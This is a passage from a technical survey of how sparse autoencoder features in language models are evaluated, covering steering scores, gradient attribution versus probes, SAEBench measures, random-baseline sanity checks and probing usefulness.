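Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and steering moves "hair" from rank 5,000 to rank 1 and raises its probability from 0.00001 to 0.8. The output score is then almost exactly 0.8. The rank makes little difference in practice, because a token with a probability of 0.01 can't rank below 100th, so the factor in brackets is at least 0.999. The score is therefore close to the probability of the best listed token after steering.

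Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. In the layers between, both scores were low.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score, and those that did often steered the model towards words that accompany the listed ones. A "contact" feature with an input score of 0.87 and an output score of 0.22 made the model repeat "lenses".

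The logit lens may cause some of this pattern. If a middle-layer feature works mainly through the layers that the lens skips, its list may be mostly unrelated to its real effect, and the feature will score low on both measures. A low output score on one prompt doesn't show that a feature has no effect.

### How much the output score improves steering

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by steering with each feature and counting listed tokens in the generated text. The average count was between 0.5 and 0.6. Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by about 0.4. Dropping the same number at random made no significant difference. But the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens, so some agreement is built in.

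A benchmark of steering methods, *AxBench* (2025), provides a more independent test because it starts from a written concept for each feature. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero. SAEs had done badly on this benchmark. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, with 1,000 pairs of a concept and a feature from two layers:

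| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

LoRA trains a small correction to the model's weights for each concept, while prompting means asking the model to include the concept. Both figures come from the original benchmark.

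Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered scores with the original unfiltered ones. Their own unfiltered scores were already higher than the originals, by 0.102 at layer 20 and 0.247 at layer 31, out of total rises of 0.355 and 0.330. The filter itself raised the score at layer 20 from 0.293 to 0.546, a factor of 1.9, and at layer 31 by a factor of only 1.2. The researchers suggest that the unfiltered scores differ because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

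The comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because SAE steering's 0.546 covers only the concepts left after filtering, while LoRA's 0.602 covers all of them. Each concept has one feature, so a filter that drops a feature drops its concept too. If the dropped concepts are hard for every method, LoRA would also score higher on the rest. Even with this possible advantage from filtering, SAE steering scored about half as well as prompting at layer 20.

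Later results are mixed. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a filter in which a language model judges each feature from descriptions of what activates it and what it changes. On 500 pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers plotted the average steering score against the share of pairs kept and compared the areas under the curves. The new filter's area was 23.2% larger than with no filter and 30.5% larger than with the output-score filter, so the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter.

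Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised method to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's performance on AxBench. When they used only the parts of the method based on interpretability, the selected features still tended to cause what their labels described. Knowing when a feature is active can therefore help with steering, at least when the features are chosen using labelled data.

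Many steering methods rank features by activation statistics, such as how much more active each feature is on positive reviews than on negative ones, and combine the top hundred or more. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, kept the top 50 features from such rankings and drew another 50 at random from roughly the next 100. Some of the 32 sets made this way steered better than the original top 100, though a few might do so by chance.

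They got a stronger result when they replaced some of the selected features with ones whose directions resembled those of the top features. This raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. They attribute the gain to feature splitting, since one part of a split concept may rank low but still push the output in the same direction.

### What natural text leaves undetermined

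Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that correlations, and any other statistics computed from activations and outputs on ordinary text, can't in general determine the effect of an intervention.

Suppose a researcher observes two prompts with activations (x₁, x₂) of (1, 0) and (3, 0), and outputs of 2 and 6. The output could be 2x₁ or 2x₁ + 5x₂, since x₂ is zero on both prompts. Every statistic computed from these prompts is the same under both formulas, but adding (0, 1) to the activation changes the output by 0 under the first and by 5 under the second. Replacing 5 with any other number, positive or negative, also fits the data.

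The proof extends this idea to any number of prompts. An intervention usually moves an activation partly in a direction in which the observed activations never vary, so the data don't show how the output responds to that part of the change.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, over 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside the observed variation in the median case. However, they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. Differences among 11 activations span at most ten dimensions, while one token's activation in these models has between 768 and 4,096. Larger groups would cover more directions. The theorem also concerns what can be learned from text and outputs alone, and a researcher who has the model can measure the effect directly.

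### Predicting an effect from gradients

Measuring every feature separately would be slow, so Guo and colleagues use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each number in the activation. The estimated effect of an intervention, which they call its attribution, is:

attribution = average over prompts of (change to the activation · gradient of the output)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient of the output is (0.5, −0.1). The output rises by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22 per unit along the feature's direction. Ablating the feature subtracts four units, so the predicted change is −0.88. One backward pass gives the gradient for a prompt, which researchers can use to estimate the effect of every feature in the dictionary.

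Guo and colleagues compared attribution with FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by how much their activations help predict the output, while accounting for correlations between features. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as ablating the 23rd, but it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. The gradient closely predicted both changes in probability.

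After seeing the overall results, the researchers wrote a rule for picking this example. It accepted only tasks where a set of features chosen by attribution had a larger effect than a set chosen by FDFI. Only one combination of model and task met all the rule's conditions. On two other prompts from that task, ablating the same 23rd feature raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007. The example illustrates how the rankings can differ, but it doesn't show how often they do.

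### Three sources of disagreement

A probe offers another way to turn a correlation into a prediction. Here it is a straight line that relates a feature's score to the output across prompts. Multiplying its slope by the average change in the score gives the predicted effect. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap between the probe and the gradient has exactly three parts:

probe's prediction − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

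The Stein residual arises when the output follows a curve, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the curve. The omitted-variable term arises when the feature's score varies together with something else that the intervention does not change. The edit–gradient covariance arises when an intervention makes larger changes on prompts where the model is more or less sensitive than usual. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but usually not for ablation.

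Guo and colleagues give a small example of each, in which the other two parts are zero. The last column adds the actual average effect:

| Part of the gap | Activation and output | Intervention | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | x is −1 or 1 equally often; output x³ | Add 1 to x | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted-variable term | x₁ and x₂ are always equal; output x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
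| Edit–gradient covariance | x is 0 or 2 equally often; output x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the second example, the probe assigns x₂'s effect to x₁. A probe that reads only the last token of a prompt can make a similar error in a language model. A feature that is active only on earlier tokens may matter a great deal, but the probe predicts that ablating it will change nothing. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features that FDFI selected had a noticeable attribution and a probe prediction at or near zero, almost always for this reason.

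The third example shows a weakness of gradients. When x is 2, the output rises by 1 for each unit of x, so the gradient predicts that setting x to 0 will lower the output by 2. But the curve flattens as x falls, and the output drops by only 1. The probe's average is exactly right here, while the attribution is twice the actual drop.

### How well gradients predict real interventions

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on four models and eleven tasks, which included naming capitals, finding antonyms and doing arithmetic. They used the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. They first added very small amounts of features that had large probe slopes, which typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. Gradients predicted these effects almost perfectly, while the slopes were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The gradients' accuracy here mainly confirms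 that they were calculated correctly, since a gradient is by definition the effect of a tiny step.

Ablating single features is a harder test:

| Model | Correct sign: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Correlation with actual effect: gradient | Correlation with actual effect: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
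| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Gradients gave the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% because a prediction of zero counted as wrong, and it predicted zero whenever a feature was inactive on the last token. Probes that averaged over all tokens mostly avoided this problem, but they still tended to overstate the attribution and often gave it the opposite sign. On the Gemma models, gradients predicted the direction of a change much better than its size.

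The method also affected which features the researchers selected. They chose up to ten features per task using one set of prompts, then ablated them together on another set. In all 28 combinations of model and task, the features chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slope. They also had a larger effect than FDFI's features in 23 of the 28 combinations, but FDFI did better on average on Gemma-2-2B, and attribution's overall advantage over FDFI was not statistically clear. The test favors attribution because attribution selects features for their predicted effect on the same output that the test measures.

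Gradients become less reliable as interventions get stronger. When Guo and colleagues steered at a strength equal to a feature's largest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the features FDFI selected, depending on the model. At five times that strength, it was off by more than half for 65% to 74%. Among the features selected for a task, attribution correctly identified the one with the strongest response in all 28 combinations when steps were small, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Random choice would succeed in about 3.

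The output score of Arad and colleagues avoids this problem because it directly measures the effect of a large intervention. But it needs a separate run of the model for each feature and uses a single prompt. A researcher could use gradients to find promising features and then test those at the intervention strength they plan to use.

### Whether the effect is consistent across contexts

A feature with a strong effect on one prompt may have a different effect on another. Ablating it always changes the activation along the same decoder direction, but later layers combine that change with information from the rest of the text.

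In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent a feature's effect is across contexts, using three dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They ablated a feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. They then compared the directions of these changes between each pair of contexts and averaged the similarities. For example, if a feature's effects on two tokens are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in three contexts, the similarities are 1, 0 and 0, and the average is one third. An average near 1 would mean that the feature has one consistent effect.

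One study examined two groups of features. The first group was active on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying an invented rule. Of 239 such features (counted once per task), only 3 had a single shared direction of effect. The second group helped change facts about which country a city is in. Of about 10,600 features in this group with enough data, 25 had a single direction of effect, and another 19% or so had effects that varied within a few directions.

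The copying and rule features still mattered. In a task where the prompt assigns labels to certain words, ablating nine such features from the TopK dictionary cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating nine other features that were about as active left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps copy a word must make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another, so it can be essential without favouring any particular token.

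These counts depend on strict definitions. More than half of the features in each group fitted none of the categories Hoang and colleagues defined. Their measure also gives equal weight to every token, including those with almost no chance of appearing. A feature could consistently make the one token that matters more likely and still look inconsistent because of small changes to other tokens.

### Whether the label describes the effect

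Even a consistent effect may differ from what a feature's label suggests. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered with features at several strengths instead of one. A feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added or subtracted the feature's direction. For scale, an activation at that layer has an average length of about 1,577:

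| Amount added | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

Adding the direction made disclaimers rarer, which suggests that it does not simply produce them. With steering at +500, the model instead began to talk about contemplation and introspection. But only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a normal range of words, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The usual check for broken text, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, found no problem with any of the steered answers.

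A feature with a similar label in Gemma-2-2B gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting 200 units of it lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, as expected from its label. But it also raised the share written mainly as "we" from 6% to 100%, which would not be expected from the label. The text stayed fluent, with 89% of answers passing the stricter check.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind. This doesn't show that such switches are rare, because steering usually damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the model's style.

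They also found that testing one feature at a time can miss a joint effect. Subtracting 500 units of any one of three Qwen features left a tomato soup recipe intact. When they subtracted 500 units of all three, 7 of 72 answers to a mix of prompts contained meaningless codes in place of content. Subtracting five other sets of three features, matched for strength, produced no such codes in 360 answers. If several features can stand in for one another, a ranking based on ablating one feature at a time will place all of them too low.

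### The choice of output

A ranking of features by causal effect depends on which output researchers measure. Suppose one feature raises the model's scores for both "Turkish" and "Kurdish" by 2, while another raises "Turkish" by 1 and lowers "Kurdish" by 1. The first feature ranks higher if the output is the score for "Turkish". If the output is the difference between the two scores, the second ranks higher, because it changes the difference by 2 and the first doesn't change it. The first feature would suit someone who wants the model to mention the languages of Turkey, while the second would suit someone who wants to change which of the two languages it names.

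## Where the criteria disagree

Consider an invented example in which three features of one dictionary might each deserve the label "French text":

| Feature | F1 score for detecting French | Rise in the probability of French output when steered | Rise in reconstruction error when deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.01 | 2% |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1% |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6% |

A is the best detector, B is the best for steering, and C matters most for reconstruction. All three results could be correct. B might be active on only a quarter of French text and on nothing else, which would give it an F1 score of 0.40, while its decoder direction strongly promotes French words. C might be active on all French text but also on Spanish and Italian. If French makes up 43% of the text that activates C, its F1 score is 0.60, and its wide use would explain why deleting it increases reconstruction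 error so much.

Combining the scores doesn't settle which feature is best, because the result depends on how we combine them. A has the highest total if we add up each row with percentages as fractions, at 0.95 against 0.71 for each of the others. But C has the best average if we rank the features on each test and average the ranks, even though A detects French better than C and B steers better than C.

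### Eight measures on the same SAEs

Whole dictionaries raise the same problem. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to score each SAE on eight measures. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with identical data in an identical order, on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Pythia-160M. Widths ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, and L0 from 20 to 1,000. The last column below refers to the widest SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, mostly with an L0 between 40 and 200:

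| Measure | What earns a high score | Matryoshka SAEs best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstructions preserve the model's predictions | No |
| Automated interpretability | A description predicts which passages activate a feature | No |
| Sparse probing | One or a few features are enough to detect a known concept | Yes |
| Absorption | General features activate on all their cases | Yes |
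| RAVEL | An edit changes one fact and leaves related facts alone | Yes |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removing a few features removes an unwanted cue | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removing one class's features harms only that class's probe | Yes |
| Unlearning | The model loses dangerous knowledge and keeps the rest | No |

For unlearning, the researchers find features that are common in texts about dangerous biology and rare in Wikipedia. Whenever one of those features activates, the researchers set it to a negative value. They then compare the model's accuracy on dangerous and ordinary questions.

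Matryoshka SAEs, which make the first part of the dictionary work on its own, reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at a given L0. But they did best on five of the eight measures, and led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR. The rankings of other types also varied by measure. P-annealing SAEs did better than Gated SAEs on absorption but worse on loss recovered. SAEs with an L1 penalty came last on loss recovered, but the widest of them, with an L0 above 200, were best at detecting a concept with a single feature.

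Wider dictionaries generally had better reconstruction and interpretability scores. But most types of dictionary did worse on absorption and SCR as they got wider, probably because broad features had split or lost cases to narrower ones. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR as they got wider and did only slightly worse on absorption.

Five wins out of eight overstates the case for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR and TPP are the two tests that failed Chanin's checks on artificial data. The SCR advantage was also absent on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues suspect represents the tested concepts poorly. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no longer the best. Their low absorption is the most convincing result, because Bussmann and colleagues also found it and the nested training objective explains it.

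The best L0 also varied by measure. Low values often helped interpretability, while higher ones improved reconstruction and reduced absorption. RAVEL and TPP scores were highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise. They advise against merging the measures into one score, because users want different things and any set of weights would be arbitrary.

### Which measures move together

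Zhang and Wang calculated rank correlations between the measures across 246 SAEBench dictionaries, using loss recovered to measure reconstruction. They also tested pairs of measures by ranking SAEs of the same model and width on each measure and multiplying the two ranks. The product is high only for an SAE that does well on both. Among ten SAEs, with 10 as the best rank, ranks of 9 and 9 give 81, while ranks of 10 and 2 give 20.

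| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction and RAVEL | 0.97 |
| Reconstruction and TPP | 0.77 |
| Reconstruction and interpretability | −0.66 |
| Reconstruction and unlearning | −0.56 |
| Interpretability and unlearning | 0.49 |
| SCR and the product for reconstruction and interpretability | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing and the same product | 0.26 |
| Absorption score and the product for non-redundancy and interpretability | 0.25 |

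Interpretability and unlearning scores tend to fall as reconstruction improves. The conflict between reconstruction and interpretability was strongest in the narrowest SAEs, where the two had a correlation of −0.88. Zhang and Wang conclude that a narrow SAE must give up some reconstruction quality to become more interpretable, and vice versa.

Differences in L0 could produce much of this pattern, because Zhang and Wang grouped the SAEs by model and width but not by L0. A low L0 tends to help interpretability but always makes good reconstruction harder, so the two criteria conflict when a researcher changes L0. They agree when the researcher changes width, since both scores generally rose with width in SAEBench. L0 may also inflate the correlation of 0.97, because RAVEL and reconstruction both improve as L0 rises. But Matryoshka SAEs did better on RAVEL despite slightly worse reconstruction,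 so RAVEL must also measure something else.

Agreement between measures also depends on how different the SAEs are. Chanin found an average rank correlation of 0.44 between measures across four SAEs of two types and two levels of sparsity. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of levels, the average was 0.08. Even two versions of the same probing test, with one feature and with ten, tended to rank those four in opposite orders, with a correlation of −0.4.

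Noise accounts for some of this disagreement. Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants with three seeds, and on several measures, including one-feature probing, a different variant scored best with each seed. He also used repeated runs on one SAE to estimate the smallest difference between two single scores that a researcher should trust. It was 0.004 for RAVEL and for one-feature probing on a collection of 113 datasets, 0.016 for interpretability, and 0.035 for one-feature probing on SAEBench's original five datasets. A reported improvement of 0.02 on those five datasets may therefore be noise.

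Probing on the larger collection was the most reliable test in Chanin's audit. On artificial data, a similar probing test also tracked how well an SAE matched the true atoms, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for combinations of atoms that the SAE had room to learn. But with 16 features, nearly every trained SAE detected single atoms with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is therefore better at identifying bad dictionaries than at separating good ones from mediocre ones.

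### Dictionaries built on random parts

These comparisons are all between trained SAEs, so they don't show how high a dictionary could score without having learned the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. These SAEs had about as many interpretable features as SAEs for trained models, and broadly similar quality scores. A later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same in many settings across a wide range of Pythia models. One likely reason is that even a random model gives each token its own vector, so a feature can respond consistently to one word and get a clear description.

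Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. They first tested normal SAEs on artificial data, where they could count how many atoms each SAE found. They drew 3,200 random atoms in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active per input, and gave each SAE the correct width and L0.

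When all atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200 atoms, counting an atom as recovered if some decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When some atoms were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the atoms and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all common ones. The recovery principle predicts a bias towards common atoms when a dictionary is too narrow, but these dictionaries had room for every atom.

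The artificial task may be harder than the real one. The artificial data has 20 active atoms in 100 dimensions, or one for every five, while an SAE with an L0 of 160 on Gemma-2-2B uses one feature for every 14 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four types on SynthSAEBench, artificial data with hierarchies and correlations, and TopK again matched the atoms best. On real activations, TopK had no such advantage, and partly random versions of it also came close to the trained version.

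For real activations, they built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

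They trained each baseline on 500 million tokens, exactly as they trained the ordinary SAEs. The results below are for BatchTopK with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
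| Frozen decoder | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each test. The trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability against the baseline's 0.87, 0.72 on probing against 0.69, and 0.72 on editing facts with RAVEL against 0.73. They conclude that these tests are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

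### How close the baselines really came

No single baseline was best on every measure. The frozen decoder had the best probing result but a poor RAVEL score. The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on RAVEL and nearly matched it on interpretability, but did worse than the frozen decoder at probing.

The gaps also look larger once we subtract the score that a useless SAE would get. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing tasks, so the trained SAE is 0.221 above chance and the soft-frozen decoder 0.159, or 72% as much. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder has only about a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAE scored only 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509, which shows that the test measured nothing useful at that layer.

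Across three layers and two types of SAE, trained dictionaries did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each comparison used only three seeds, so the remaining comparisons don't show that the dictionaries performed equally well. The interpretability scores came from a single run with 200 features per dictionary.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A similarity limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. A direction that starts perpendicular to an atom can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, far more than a random direction would have in 2,304 dimensions. The encoder is also trained without constraint. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start will almost certainly be more than 37 degrees from any given atom, so the baseline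 can't match the atom closely, but a partial match may be enough for many tests.

A stricter limit weakens this objection. With a required similarity of 0.95, a direction could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular atom. The variance explained fell to 69.1%, but the RAVEL score was still 0.681, compared with 0.720 for the trained SAE. The test therefore probably doesn't depend much on finding the right directions.

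One possible explanation is that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points for much of training. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder mostly learns to choose useful combinations from a large set of arbitrary directions.

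They also consider the objection that features might be meaningful in groups even if single features are not. Probing with five features somewhat supports this, since the gap between the trained SAE and the best baseline in the table grows from 0.029 to 0.052. They reply that the gap is still small, and that people label and steer single features, so a dictionary whose features are meaningful only in groups would undermine the main use of SAEs.

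### What the baselines imply for each criterion

Sparsity can't distinguish these dictionaries, because the researchers gave the baselines the same L0 as the trained SAEs. Reconstruction distinguishes them best, but on the artificial data an SAE explained 71% of the variance while missing more than nine tenths of the atoms. A faithful dictionary must reconstruct well, but good reconstruction is poor evidence that its features are the model's own.

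Interpretability is the criterion with the most serious problem, because a dictionary can get a high average score even if most of its directions are random or the language model has learned nothing. The descriptions may still be true, since a feature can respond to expressions of time whatever its origin. The score can therefore be evidence of when a feature is active, but not of how the model works.

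The evidence on independence and causal effect comes from RAVEL. Its trained mask can choose from 73,728 features, so it may find a combination that changes a city's country even if no single feature represents countries. Tests that ablate or steer one chosen feature don't have this weakness, but the study did not include them. The study's results also don't make a measured effect less real, since even a random direction can change the output.

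Stability would probably distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones, though Korznikov and colleagues did not test this. Two frozen decoders with different seeds would have almost unrelated directions. If two soft-frozen features started in unrelated directions and each turned as far as allowed towards the same atom, their similarity would be about 0.36. Song and colleagues measured an average of 0.74 for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. Stability alone isn't enough, as principal components show, but it could rule out dictionaries that pass the other tests by chance.

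Some measures do pass a check of this kind. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses two collections of images with human-labelled concepts, one of birds and one of everyday scenes. Two scores based on matching fell sharply when the researchers replaced trained SAEs with an untrained SAE or with random activations. A third score, TAPAScore, also clearly separated the trained SAEs from these baselines. The existing measure MS barely changed, and CKNNA was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. These results only partly answer the challenge, because a wholly untrained SAE is easier to beat than a soft-frozen decoder, and the matching scores have not yet been tested against soft-frozen decoders on language models.

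Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

### Usefulness on known concepts

If tests of quality are this easy to pass, researchers could instead judge a dictionary by whether it helps with a task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried this with probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods, including logistic regression,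 that used the activations of Gemma-2-9B directly.

The researchers tested whether adding SAEs to the standard methods would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Under this procedure, adding a method can make the result worse. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both sets, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. Adding the SAE probe would lower the test AUC from 0.90 to 0.88, because the researchers would choose it for its higher validation score.

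With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong, because a ready-made set of concepts might keep a classifier from learning noise. They found no meaningful gain in any of these cases. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

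Readable features did help diagnose some failures. For the task of recognising sentences containing "living room", the eight chosen features included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects related to scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the AUC on the changed test data by 0.024. The researchers also used SAEs to find mislabelled data and misleading cues, but simple methods without SAEs gave similar results.

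These results are consistent with SAEBench, where all SAEs clearly beat a probe that chose from the activation's raw numbers in the same way. That probe scored 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. An SAE feature is a better detector than a single raw number, but a classifier that can use all the raw numbers is better still. We should expect this, because the SAE computes its features from the activation and can't add information about the concept. The comparison with single numbers is relevant to someone who wants a short explanation, but someone who only wants accuracy needs the comparison with all of them.

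Kantamneni and colleagues also found that probes worked better on SAEs with a higher L0, while width mattered little. A low L0 tends to make features easier to interpret, so someone who wants both a readable dictionary and an accurate probe has to compromise.

### Usefulness for finding unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such tests measure SAEs on the wrong kind of task. In probing, and in steering benchmarks such as AxBench, a researcher names the concept in advance, and people already have good tools for that, including prompts and labelled examples. In other tasks, the researcher has to find the concept. For example, a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can't label examples of a concept that nobody has thought of yet. A dictionary supplies a long but manageable list of candidate concepts.

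Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses. Researchers train an SAE on text embeddings, select the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and have a language model describe them. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. Another example is a study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was already active, which suggested that the model plans its rhyme before writing the second line, and the researchers confirmed this with interventions.

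Peng and colleagues point out that an unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of work. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 headlines mention protests and get 300 clicks each, while the rest get 200. A feature that is active on only 60 of the protest headlines would be a poor detector because it misses 40% of them. But headlines that activate it average 300 clicks and the others about 204, so the feature still leads the researcher to the right concept. The researcher can then label all 1,000 headlines for protests and measure the true difference of 100 clicks without using the feature again.

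This check works only for concepts that the dictionary has suggested. If a general feature has lost its cases to more specific ones, the researcher may never think to test the general concept. Missing features matter at least as much for discovery as for detection, and are harder to notice.

The argument also covers two aims. A hypothesis about headlines needs only a concept that predicts clicks, whether or not the language model uses it. An explanation of how a model rhymes needs a feature that the model uses, which is why the interventions were essential. A dictionary with frozen random directions might still generate good hypotheses. Adding one to the comparison of hypothesis generators would show how much of their success depends on learned features.

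Newer work that Peng and colleagues cite mostly follows the same pattern. Researchers have used SAEs to find differences between versions of a model, such as the larger version's better handling of archaic spellings. Others studied what predicts people's choices between chatbot answers and found a surprising preference for toxic ones. Researchers have also used SAEs on protein models to find features that predict how well a protein withstands heat. Peng and colleagues also cite better results on known concepts, including the filtered steering of Arad and colleagues, and don't claim that SAEs must fail there. They acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. For example, anyone who wants to stop a model from giving dangerous instructions already knows what to look for.

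### Whether a purpose can settle the choice

Knowing the purpose settles many disagreements between criteria. In the French example, someone who wants to make a model write French should choose B, however poorly it detects French. Someone who wants to filter French text should consider A first. How much deleting C worsens reconstruction is irrelevant to both.

The purpose has to be more specific than "detecting French", though, because any of the three features could be best for that, depending on which errors matter more. F1 weights missed cases and false alarms equally. If missed cases are worse and a person will check every alarm, C may be a better filter than A, because C is active on all French text, even though 57% of its alarms would be false. If false alarms are worse, B might be best, since it never gives one.

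Researchers who release a dictionary for general use have to fix its width and L0 before they know whether people will use it for probing, steering or discovery. SAEBench found that these choices help some uses and harm others. The researchers could train several dictionaries and publish all eight scores for each, as Karvonen and colleagues did, but users would still need a test close to their own task, and the differences between dictionaries would have to exceed the noise that Chanin measured.

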